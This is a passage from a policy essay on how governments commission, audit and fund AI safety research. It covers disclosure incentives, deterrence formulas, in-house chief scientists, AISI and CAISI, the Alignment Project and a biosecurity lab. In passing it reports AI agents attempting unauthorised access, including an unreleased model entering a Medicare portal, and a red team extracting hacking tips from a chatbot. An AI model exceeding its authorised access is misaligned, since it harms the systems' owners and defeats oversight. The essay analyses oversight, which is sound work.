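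The reasoning also fails if officials can't tell whether the developer has looked. Suppose they think there is an even chance that nobody there has searched the logs. Silence might then mean only that the developer doesn't know its rate, so one that found a rate of 7 or 8 can stay silent without officials concluding that its rate is that high. Their best estimate from silence is now about 5.8, which makes a developer with a rate of 8 look considerably safer than it is. OpenAI was silent about the Medicare breach both before and after it knew, and nobody in Canberra could have told the difference. A department can restore much of the force of scepticism by making the developer prove that it has searched, even before asking what it found.

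### Why two opposed investigators can beat a neutral one

So far the developer has had the information, or could get it easily. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider a decision-maker who needs somebody to find the arguments for and against a policy. In Beniers and colleagues' account of the model, she can't verify how hard an investigator searched, and can tie pay only to her eventual decision.

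Suppose the department tightens its rules on AI agents if it receives only evidence of danger, relaxes them if it receives only evidence of safety, and leaves them alone if it receives both or neither. A neutral investigator that has found evidence of danger has a reason to stop looking, because finding evidence of safety as well would leave the rules unchanged and earn it the same pay as finding nothing. Two investigators on opposite sides don't have this problem, since each gains only when the decision favors its side.

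In an invented example, each search costs £100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding evidence. An investigator paid only if the rules are tightened succeeds when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A prize of about £476,000 would therefore just cover its costs on average. The same prize would cover the opponent's costs, so the department expects to pay £200,000 in total, the cost of the two searches.

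A neutral investigator needs a prize for a change of rules in either direction. It has a 42% chance of winning if it searches both sides and 30% if it searches only one. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the prize has to be about £833,000 to make that search worthwhile, which raises the department's expected bill to £350,000. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing to the investigator's chance of winning, and no prize would persuade it to search both sides.

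The result does not depend entirely on paying an evaluator according to the policy it produces, which few departments would do. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that pay for the information itself, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial investigators.

A developer is already an advocate for its model, because it gains from a reassuring result whether or not the department rewards it for one. The department mainly lacks someone who gains from finding a danger, so it could pay an outside team for finding one. Beniers and colleagues show that the department can save money by having one side report before the other begins. If the developer has produced evidence of safety, the department can promise to pay the outside team when the team's evidence stops the department from relaxing the rules. Working in sequence takes longer, which may matter if the developer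 plans to release the model in the meantime.

The critics must be able to search for evidence, however, and nobody in the model can forge or conceal it. If the developer won't share its logs, the outside team may find nothing either because there is nothing to find or because it lacked access to the evidence. An official who treats this as a fair contest would be worse off than one who knew they had heard only the developer's side.

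### How likely detection has to be

The models of interested parties and of opposed investigators both rule out lying. To see what would deter a lie, suppose the developer knows the true result is bad but can report a good one. If nobody notices the lie, the developer gains G compared with telling the truth. If somebody does, it loses that gain and incurs a penalty P. Let q be the chance that somebody notices.

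On average, misreporting is worth (1 − q) × G − q × P, and honesty is worth zero by comparison. Honesty pays at least as well when q × P is no smaller than (1 − q) × G, or in other words when

q ≥ G / (G + P)

In a hypothetical case, a favourable report would win a small developer £3 million of further business, and a false report, if caught, would cost it £9 million in repaid fees and cancelled government contracts. A checker who catches one false report in four would remove the developer's expected financial gain from lying, because the break-even chance of detection is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

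In the other case, an unfavourable finding would cost a large developer £50 million in delayed sales, but the contract lets the department recover only its £1 million fee. To deter a false report, the department would need a 50/51, or about 98%, chance of detecting it, and an audit is very unlikely to be that good. The department could instead raise the penalty, but with a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be £150 million. A developer is unlikely to accept that risk for a £1 million contract. Contract penalties alone are therefore a weak deterrent when a favourable finding is worth far more than the contract, and the department has to look for larger penalties elsewhere, for example in law.

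Late detection makes this worse. The formula assumes that a developer caught misreporting loses the whole gain, but if the checker finds the error a year after the product went on sale, the developer may keep most of it. If it keeps all of it, the condition becomes q ≥ G / P, and the small developer's threshold rises from 25% to about 33%. Even certain detection would not deter the large developer, because it gains £50 million and pays back £1 million.

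### Reputation and repeated dealings

A developer stands to lose more than the contract, though. If customers would take £150 million of business elsewhere after a public scandal, the large developer's threshold falls from 98% to 25%. Reputational damage is probably the only penalty of this size that a department can impose without new legislation. But it works only if the department can publish what it finds and customers care about it. A customer who buys a coding assistant may not care much about a false report on how the model behaved in training.

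Repeated dealings help too. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who takes advice from a biased advocate over a series of important decisions. Because she learns each time how accurate the advice was, the advocate has less incentive to distort it. In the audit condition, the prospect of future work adds to P. If the large developer expected another ten contracts, each worth £1 million in profit, it would have £11 million to lose and the threshold would drop to 82%, which is still far too high. Repeated dealings also require the planner to find out between decisions whether the advice was good. A department that receives a reassuring safety study may wait years for an event that proves it wrong, and in the meantime a developer could build a good reputation on untested reports.

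A long relationship can also have effects that analysing one contract at a time will miss. *Principals, agents and research programmes* draws on programmes run by Britain, the European Union and the European Science Foundation to argue that principal–agent theory can't capture the cumulative and collective consequences of research funding. A department might commission ten sound studies from one developer and end up with a research field that uses that developer's definitions and tools, though nobody chose this in any of the contracts.

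### Staff who care about safety

The audit condition treats a developer as a single calculating person, but a real company employs many people, some of whom joined to work on safety. They may search carefully without a bonus and may refuse to put their names to a false result. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for similar motivation in their example, where teachers teach some higher-level skills without being rewarded for it. The case for a fixed fee depends on that willingness.

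Conscientious staff make a false report less attractive and more likely to be exposed, since people who know the truth may tell somebody. The formula understates this safeguard unless the values of G and q reflect it. The safeguard's strength depends on who controls the report. Even when researchers do excellent work, managers or lawyers can decide which parts of it the customer receives. An official who has met only the researchers may trust the company more than its internal procedures justify.

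### Imperfect audits

Auditors can miss false reports. If they recognise 60% of the false reports they examine, q is 60% of the share of reports the department audits. The department must then audit about 42% of reports, instead of 25%, to deter the small developer. Even auditing every report would not deter the large developer.

Auditors also make mistakes in the other direction. Two careful people can disagree about whether an agent exceeded its authority, and a department might take an honest disagreement for a lie. If f is the chance that an honest developer pays the penalty anyway, honesty becomes less attractive and the condition changes to

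q ≥ (G + f × P) / (G + P)

With f at 10%, the small developer's threshold rises from 25% to 32.5%. A larger penalty makes lying costlier, but it also makes a wrongful accusation costlier. A developer that fears being wrongly accused may decline the contract or write a report too cautious to be useful. The department can reduce this danger by agreeing on definitions before the work begins.

### Developers that do not know the answer

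The audit condition fails most seriously when the developer has never looked for problems and so has none to hide. OpenAI was in this position for weeks after the Medicare breach. A penalty for misreporting would not have made it look sooner and might have discouraged it from looking, because a heavy penalty for concealing known problems gives a company an incentive not to find them.

A thorough search can cost a developer far more than the contract pays. Suppose the search has a one in ten chance of finding something that would cost the developer £50 million if reported honestly. Its expected cost is then £5 million before staff costs, five times the value of a £1 million contract. A developer could accept the money, run a shallow search and report the result with complete honesty.

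Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, models a sender who gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender has discovered. A department in this position would know as much as the developer, but the developer might not know very much. The department therefore needs to check how well the developer searched as well as the figure it reported, for example by having someone else plant incidents and counting how many the developer finds.

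## The in-house chief scientist and the staff a funder needs

A department can demand proof that a developer searched its records properly, but it needs someone on its own staff who can tell whether the search was proper. In Rothschild's scheme that person was the *chief scientist*, a senior scientist inside the funding body who helps decide what research to commission and judges the results. Rothschild preferred this title to *chief scientific adviser*, which now usually means a senior scientist whose main task is to advise ministers on policy. His reason, which Parker quotes, was that the holder "must be closely associated with the decisions" about research programmes and their funding. Officials can disregard an adviser when they make those decisions.

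The 1972 White Paper gave the agriculture ministry's chief scientist the duty of advising on all the ministry's policy as well as commissioning research. For the environment department, it mentioned only commissioning research.

### From a worry to a finding

Lord Bessborough told the Lords in 1972 that a customer without scientific training needs help to express its requirements "in a form in which scientists at the bench can begin to help him", according to Hansard's *Government research and development*. If a minister asks whether AI agents are breaking into government computers, for example, the question is too vague for a research team to start from. The chief scientist has to settle which models the minister is worried about, over what period, and whether a failed attempt counts. After asking the developer what its logs record, the department might narrow the question to how often an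 agent tried to obtain data or run commands without authorisation, successfully or not, in training runs with internet access between January and June.

The next task is to find people who can answer the question. The developer has to supply the runs, but a university team might write the search filters, and the agencies whose servers the agents visited could supply logs for comparison. Knowing how to split this work takes some experience of doing it.

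The chief scientist then approves the design or sends it back. If one run in every thousand contains an incident, somebody who reads 300 random runs has a 74% chance of finding no incidents. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. A developer that offers to read 300 may be sincere, but the department would be paying for a study that is likely to miss the problem.

When the report arrives, the chief scientist has to judge whether the work supports the conclusion. It helps to ask for some of the runs that the filters flagged and the readers then dismissed, because those are the cases where the developer's definition of an incident mattered.

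The last task is to tell ministers what the result does not show. If the team read 3,000 random runs and found nothing, the true rate of incidents is probably below one in a thousand, provided they would have recognised an incident. But OpenAI's review after the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. A rate of one in two thousand would be consistent with the team's result and would still mean half a million incidents in a billion runs. A clean result for this model is also weak evidence about the next one.

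AISI's directors did this part of the job in November 2026, when they briefed the Prime Minister on the risks of advanced AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A minister who hears only that a model passed its tests may assume that such evidence exists. The directors also said they were "highly uncertain" about their main conclusion, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

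### The agriculture and environment models

Both departments appointed distinguished scientists in the 1970s, ranked them one grade below the top official and gave them a voice on the departmental board, but the two departments gave them quite different powers.

| | Agriculture | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the budget for outside research | The chief scientist | Policy officials |
| Who set the programme | The chief scientist, with advice from industry and the research council | The chief scientist proposed it each year after consulting policy officials, and ministers approved it |
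| Where most of the scientists worked | In a central team | In policy units |
| Who did the work | Mainly research council institutes and the ministry's own laboratories | A wider range of contractors |
| Chief scientist's control over policy | None | From about 1980, also ran environmental protection policy |

The agriculture ministry's central team had six very senior scientists as liaison officers and an administrative division to place the contracts. The chief scientist's budget did not cover the ministry's own laboratories and experimental farms, or its veterinary and fisheries research, on which the ministry spent far more. In the early 1980s the ministry spent over £300 million a year on research, in 2016 prices, and the environment department spent about half that.

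Parker prefers the environment department's model because its scientists sat beside the people making policy, even though they too spent much of their time commissioning research. In the agriculture department, a scientist in the central team might know what a study had found but never meet the official who needed to know. Neither department put its scientists together with its economists, and Parker often had the impression that policymakers could play one group off against the other.

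Under the environment model, a policy official who holds the money can decline to fund a study that might make the policy look bad, a weakness that matters more for safety research. Agriculture's chief scientist was safer from that pressure, but he made little use of his freedom, since the research programme hardly changed. Martin Holdgate, the environment department's chief scientist from 1976, had a difficult relationship with the Natural Environment Research Council and remembered the post as one of the least rewarding of his career. Customers should probably expect some friction when they ask contractors hard questions.

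### Decline in the 1980s and the return to advice

The agriculture ministry split its chief scientist's post into two lower-ranking ones in 1980, one for agriculture and one for food and fisheries. Holdgate's successor at the environment department took over at a lower grade in 1988. Later in the 1980s, the agriculture ministry also gave policy officials control of its research budgets, which their counterparts at the environment department had held from the start. The chief scientists kept what Parker calls a "double-lock" on the money but now mostly advised on plans and strategy.

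The ministry's science staff roughly tripled in these years, partly because it funded many small projects. If a contract of any size takes an official fifteen days to place and supervise, ten large contracts take 150 days and a hundred small ones take 1,500. The budget was still high, so officials also had to find enough small projects to use it up. A decade earlier, a speaker in the Lords had asked for assurances that departments were not "proliferating small schemes at the expense of good big ones" (Hansard, 1977).

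After the BSE inquiry reported in 2000, chief scientific advisers replaced chief scientists as the senior scientists in departments. The new Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, which took over from the agriculture ministry in 2001, put an adviser back on its board. Parker helped to lead a reorganisation that moved scientists and their research budgets into policy teams and put scientists and economists under common leadership. He concedes that falling research budgets helped, because specialists with less money to spend had more time to think about what they already knew.

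The change of title therefore marked a real change in the work, but a funder of AI safety research needs someone who both advises and commissions. An adviser who never commissions anything depends on whatever research developers choose to do, while a chief scientist who only commissions may have no time to read the results. The funder's budget should grow no faster than the number of people it has who can read the research it pays for.

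### Why a buyer needs to do some research itself

An *intelligent customer* is a buyer with enough in-house expertise to specify technical work, supervise it and judge the result. The agriculture ministry lost much of this ability while it was hiring scientists. The inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 concluded that the defence ministry had failed to act as an intelligent customer for a safety assessment of its Nimrods.

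Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) why such expertise is hard to buy when the need arises. They defined *absorptive capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends on what the firm's staff already know, much of which they learn by doing their own research. A firm's research therefore produces both findings and staff who can understand other people's findings. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to see why later work matters, and so never catch up.

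In the access study, somebody who has run AI agents and read their logs would know that a filter for the word "password" misses an agent that finds a key in a configuration file. This would be hard to learn from a finished report, which doesn't list what a poor search missed. The theory is about companies that use knowledge to make money, and it doesn't establish how much research is enough for a department. But it suggests that the research should resemble the work the department buys, so a team that publishes excellent papers on AI and employment would not be much help here.

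The US government had reached a similar conclusion in 1962, after President Kennedy asked a group led by his budget director, David Bell, to review its heavy use of contractors for research and development. The Bell Report accepted that contractors would go on doing most of the work, but insisted that officials must still decide what work to do, supervise it and evaluate the results. It warned that the government was losing the scientists who could do this to contractors that paid more. It recommended better salaries for senior scientists and more demanding work for the government's own laboratories. The laboratory work matters because good scientists who only supervise other people's experiments tend to leave, and those who stay fall behind.

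Britain's defence ministry had to decide how much of this ability to keep when it broke up its research agency in July 2001. About three-quarters of the staff went into QinetiQ, a company the ministry then sold in stages. Some 3,000 people stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They kept the work that the ministry thought a private owner should not control, such as chemical and biological defence, research shared with allies, and impartial advice on what to buy. Dstl does its own research and also manages much of what the ministry buys from others, so the people who judge contractors' work have colleagues who do similar work. The ministry could make this choice only because it already employed the scientists, whereas a government that wants a similar laboratory for AI has to recruit most of its staff from outside.

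### AISI and CAISI in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to one. It gives its funding as £66 million a year and says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its staff can earn up to £145,000 below senior leadership level, and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

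The institute does enough hands-on work to build the expertise it needs to understand and use outside research. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, so they know least about the subject they would most need to understand for the access study.

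AISI's leadership has changed quickly. In June 2026 it listed an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ, Adam Beaumont, and three technical leaders: Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a government adviser and technology entrepreneur, and Nate Burnikell, who joined as chief strategy officer, came from the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up her post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's website now calls Irving its "Former Chief Scientist", and in October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in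 the research director's job. These changes don't prove that AISI has lost its technical judgement, because most of the knowledge is in the teams, but the people who approved a five-year study in June could already have left those posts.

The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, has since been acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). He also runs the National Institute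 of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

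Closeness to the head of government becomes a risk when the government can keep an unwelcome finding quiet. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listing advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and until September Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. AISI faces some of this risk too. It keeps much of its research private, and the public saw its November letter because the Prime Minister asked it to publish, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

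### Hiring from the developers

Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. AISI would have struggled without people like them, because frontier developers publish little of what they know about training and testing their newest models. Someone who worked on one of those models last year will know which records exist and which excuses are plausible. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a funder has to keep recruiting.

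Staff may go easy on a company they hope to join. A tester on £145,000 who thinks a friendly report would raise her chance of a £1 million job by 15 percentage points has an expected gain of £150,000, more than a year's pay. But a developer may prefer to hire a tester who embarrassed it, since a red team's job is to find flaws. The temptation is probably stronger for staff who negotiate access or advise on whether a model is ready for release than for testers, because outsiders can't easily tell whether they were too lenient.

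Shared assumptions are harder to guard against, since they can affect people who want nothing from their old employer. Someone whose team at a developer logged failed break-ins as bugs may, without thinking, leave them out of an incident count. British agriculture's first two chief scientists after 1972 had both worked in institutes that did the Agricultural Research Council's research, as had a deputy and a later successor. Relations with the council were cordial, and the scientists' background may help to explain why they asked so few awkward questions about who was using the work. But Holdgate had also run a research council institute, and he did not get on with his council, so a scientist's previous employer is an unreliable guide to how they will act in the job.

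A funder can reduce the problem by hiring from several sectors. AISI employs people from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Cohen and Levinthal recommend this kind of mixture for a different reason. They argue that colleagues need enough shared knowledge to understand one another, and enough different knowledge for one of them to notice what the others have missed.

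Financial interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. He told The New York Times that the choice was "expensive". Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to as much as $900 billion. A recruit with shares in an unlisted company may have to wait for a chance to sell, and should not work on that company's models until then.

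In the United States, it is a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. For a year, ethics rules normally bar new officials from working on specific matters involving a former employer. Former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they handled themselves. But these rules do not generally stop a tester from joining the developer whose model she tested. A separate law bars some officials from taking a contractor's pay for a year, but only if they dealt with a contract worth more than $10 million, so it does not cover a small safety study or an unpaid testing agreement. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules can require civil servants to get approval for an outside job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose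 a waiting period or limit their contact with former colleagues.

Secondments, in which people work for the funder while still employed elsewhere, need stricter limits. The main US scheme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, non-profits and other governments, but not ordinary companies. An engineer on loan from a developer could usefully teach a department's staff to read the developer's logs, but should not help choose the contractor or judge the report, and should not see how the department plans to test the developer's next model.

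### Powers for a chief scientist for AI safety

A chief scientist for AI safety would need the power to do the following.

1. Block a commission before the department signs it. Once the work has started, the department usually has to accept the design. Agriculture's double lock would serve: the policy official decides what the department needs to know, and the chief scientist decides whether the study could find it out.
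2. Spend part of the research budget without a policy official's approval. Scientists will notice some dangers first, and an official who fears an awkward answer should not be able to prevent the question.
3. Reserve staff time for in-house research and leave contract administration to other people. Otherwise the scientists will spend their time placing contracts, as they did in agriculture, and gradually lose the ability to judge the work.
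4. Pay scarce specialists more than the usual civil service rates. The department can't match developers' salaries, but it can reduce the sacrifice enough to keep people for longer than a short tour of duty.
5. Order a second team to check any result, without the consent of the contractor or the policy official. Both may be happy with a reassuring answer and have no wish to test it.
6. See the minister alone. A former junior minister recalled in 1977 that chief scientists had commonly needed an administrator beside them "as a nanny", according to Hansard. An administrator who is present can soften a warning or discourage the scientist from giving it.
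7. Publish findings, with their limits, on a date fixed in advance. The chief scientist could withhold details that would help an attacker, but ministers and developers should not be able to hold back a report because its conclusion is unwelcome.
8. Take staff off work in which they have an interest. Someone outside the chief scientist's office should decide the chief scientist's own conflicts, because Davies found two successive chief scientists at the health department siding with the research council they were supposed to commission.
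9. Stay in post for a fixed term unless the minister gives Parliament or Congress a reason for dismissal. A chief scientist who can lose the job within days has good reason to avoid using the other eight powers.

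## Choosing who does the research and who pays for it

Once a chief scientist has approved a question, the department must decide who will answer it. It can use its own laboratory, pay a university or non-profit, pay the frontier developer, or assemble a joint team. These options differ mainly in how much the researchers depend on the developer.

| Who does the work | What they can study | What they need from the developer | How it can go wrong |
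|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's own laboratory | Released models, and unreleased ones that a developer agrees to share | Access to models, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and to records | The developer withdraws access, or ministers keep an unwelcome result quiet |
| Universities and non-profits | Theory, new methods, and models that anyone can download | Often nothing, sometimes credits or access | The work arrives too late, or does not fit the systems that developers build |
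| A frontier developer | Its own unreleased models, training runs and incidents | Nearly everything, including judgement | Commercial interests shape the answer, or the funder pays for work already planned |
| A joint team | Questions that need both the developer's records and an outside opinion | Records, staff time and consent to publish | The developer blocks publication, or nobody is clearly responsible for mistakes |

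Universities can do much safety research without a developer's help. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced grants to economists at Yale and MIT and to researchers at Stanford, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The economists are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and they need nothing from a developer. The Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They can start with small models, but only someone who can train a very large one can find out whether the method still works at that scale.

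A funder's own laboratory is well suited to work that must stay secret and to tests that must be repeated on every new model. A university team has little reason to keep repeating a test after its grant ends.

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, launched in November 2024, combines experts from government, universities and industry, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. The journalist Brian Sims reported that it began with £8.22 million of government money and an invitation to industry to invest. In a joint team, outsiders can find out more quickly what a company's records mean. But if the developer's staff help write the conclusions, the department no longer has an outside opinion. In the access study, the company's engineers could retrieve and explain the logs while outsiders choose the sample and write the report.

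### Whether to pay developers

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also concedes that in many other kinds of useful research "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Developers have an interest in the first claim, so the concession is more persuasive. It suggests that a funder should choose outside researchers unless the work needs something those researchers can't get.

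Some safety research needs the developer's cooperation, including any study of the unreleased model that entered the Medicare portal. The cost of computing is also a barrier, because an experiment might require training several large models that differ in only one respect, and training one such model can cost more than a whole public grant programme.

Public funding can also make a worthwhile study happen when a developer wouldn't pay for it alone. Suppose a study would cost a developer £2 million, and its findings would be worth £1.5 million to the developer and £10 million to everyone else, including its rivals. The developer won't do the study without funding, but a public contribution of just over £500,000 would make it worth the developer's while. If the findings were instead worth £2.5 million to the developer, it would do the study anyway, and the contribution would fund no extra research.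 Only the developer knows what the findings are worth to it, and it has an incentive to understate that value.

Critics can fairly ask why taxpayers should subsidise such rich companies. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). At that rate, a £1 million contract would cover about an hour of its expenses. Companies in other industries pay to show that their products are safe, as drug makers do with clinical trials. The objection is strong when public money would pay for routine tests of a model before its release. It is weaker for research that would help every developer, since no single company would get most of the benefit.

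The objection also shows how little the money can do. A company that spends this much can afford a £1 million study. If it hasn't done one, the more likely reason is that it is short of experienced staff or unwilling to produce an awkward result. A small contract mostly gives the department the right to set the question and insist on an answer.

Paying developers also uses money that could build expertise elsewhere. AISI's 60 grants came from a fund of about £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, so the £10 million for a developer contract could instead fund about 22 such projects. Those projects would also train people who could later check a developer's work, which the developer's own staff could not do independently unless they left.

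The department would therefore do best to pay a developer only for narrow tasks, such as retrieving a set of logs or running an experiment that an outside team has designed, and to leave the rest of the budget for the outside team.

### Testing whether the money adds anything

Economists call funding *additional* if it produces work that would not otherwise have happened. A department can roughly check this by asking for the developer's existing research plan, with dates and staff numbers, before it mentions money. If the plan already includes the study, the department should pay only for changes to it, such as a wider sample or a promise to publish. This works best the first time, because a developer that expects the request can leave out projects the department might fund.

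A developer can also accept money for one study and move its own staff off another. The department would see a finished report and might not notice that the company's total safety effort had stayed the same. To catch this, the department needs figures for the whole safety team's staff and computing before and after the award.

A lottery would give better evidence of how much extra research the funding produces. Suppose the department and the developer agree on twenty worthwhile studies, each costing £1 million, and the department funds ten of them chosen at random. If the developer has completed eight of the funded studies and three of the other ten after two years, it would probably have done about three of the funded ones anyway. The department has therefore paid £10 million for about five extra studies, or about £2 million each.

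With ten studies in each group, the estimate is rough, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of funding about one time in thirty. The developer could also bias the test by holding back the unfunded studies to look more dependent on public money than it is. To detect this, the department would have to check what work the developer gave the staff instead.

Testing whether a grant was needed is easier with outsiders, since there are more of them and most can't easily delay their work to impress a funder. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. It could find out how many of the other 41 teams went ahead with money from elsewhere, focusing on those that only just missed out, because they most resemble the weakest teams that got funding.

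Research that would not happen without public money can still be a waste of money. Industry took over only a limited amount of the farm research that the Thatcher government stopped funding. The public money had evidently paid for work that industry would not have funded, but some of that work may have been research that nobody wanted.

### The Alignment Project

In Britain's recent safety programmes, money has mostly gone from developers to funds and institutions that the government sets up, whereas the Pentagon has contracts that pay developers directly. The main British example is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. It funds research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

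Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when £12 million in new contributions brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that total. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the other backers include Australia's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA.

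AISI can't spend all the support as it likes. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the research organisation through which Canada contributes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Its *How to apply* describes the procedure. AISI first scored short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Its timetable allowed one week for this. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a *research sponsor*, an expert assigned by AISI. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions. Excluding them was sensible, because someone who has spent a month on a proposal will probably want it to win.

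The weak point is a rule that lets each funder also score applications by its own criteria, because a developer could use it to direct its money to topics that suit it. AISI or a charity could still pay for other topics, but the mix of funded research would shift. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The timing supports this, since OpenAI's contribution became public on the day AISI announced the winners. At the average grant, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about twelve projects. A list of which funder paid for which project, with the scores, would let outsiders check whether the projects OpenAI paid for differ from the rest.

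The advisory board has seven members. One works for Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI's published rules for choosing projects do not mention the advisory board, so these links are not evidence of favouritism. Almost any group of qualified advisers would have such links because the field is small, but the fund should still say who withdrew from which decisions.

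The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps more control after making an award. Recipients of its own money must accept its standard terms, and it normally pays them monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. Paying in arrears protects the taxpayer but is harder on a small non-profit with no reserves than on a university. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by AISI, allows payment in advance in exceptional cases.

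The programme's future is less secure than its first round suggested. In February AISI promised a second round for the summer, but it later said on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who moved into alignment because of a first grant may have to leave the field. AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund of £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Neither fund provides the steady support that outside researchers need.

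### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced about £600 million for AI, mostly to protect against threats to health and security. AISI's extra £120 million is almost twice its current annual budget and more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Another £100 million will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

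The two awards differ in what the developers contribute. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide the lab with £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and "look to provide" access to its models, but has not committed to providing it.

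If both companies give the full amount, the lab will have £300 million in nominal resources, two thirds of it from the companies. If Anthropic gives half its maximum, the companies' share falls to 60%. But a credit's list price differs from both its cost to the company and its value to the lab. If each £1 of credit costs 40p to supply, a £100 million pledge costs the company £40 million, and perhaps less if its computers would otherwise stand idle.

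The value to the lab depends on what it would have bought with cash. If it values each £1 of credit at v pounds, the companies' share of its real resources is

share = 200v / (100 + 200v)

If the lab values the credits at full list price (v = 1), the share is 67%. It falls to 50% if the lab values them at half that price, and to 33% at a quarter. A lab that needs biologists and equipment as well as computing could easily find the last pounds of credit worth very little.

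The access may be worth more than the credits. Developers limit their public models' answers about dangerous biology, and credits are useless for questions the model refuses to answer. OpenAI will give the lab access through a defensive biology programme, which is for "vetted partners", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The lab could not buy this access on the open market, so its value can't be estimated from list prices.

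A credit also differs from cash because the lab can spend it only with the company that gave it. A lab can't use Anthropic's credits to pay a rival developer or a virologist's salary. Researchers who use one model every day will build software around it and learn its quirks, so giving credits may be a good way for the company to win a customer.

The arrangement is easier to defend for vaccine research than it would be for testing the donors' models. Trials can show whether a vaccine works, whoever supplied the software. But if the lab discovered that a donor's model could help someone make a pathogen, it would have to report a company it relied on. AISI already tests models for such dangers and should continue to, because it has its own public budget.

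Much depends on who runs the lab. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the government announced no director, site or start date, and did not say over what period the £100 million would be spent. It had not yet named the scientific advisory committee either. The people involved already know one another. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, quotes a warm welcome from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

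### If the credits stop

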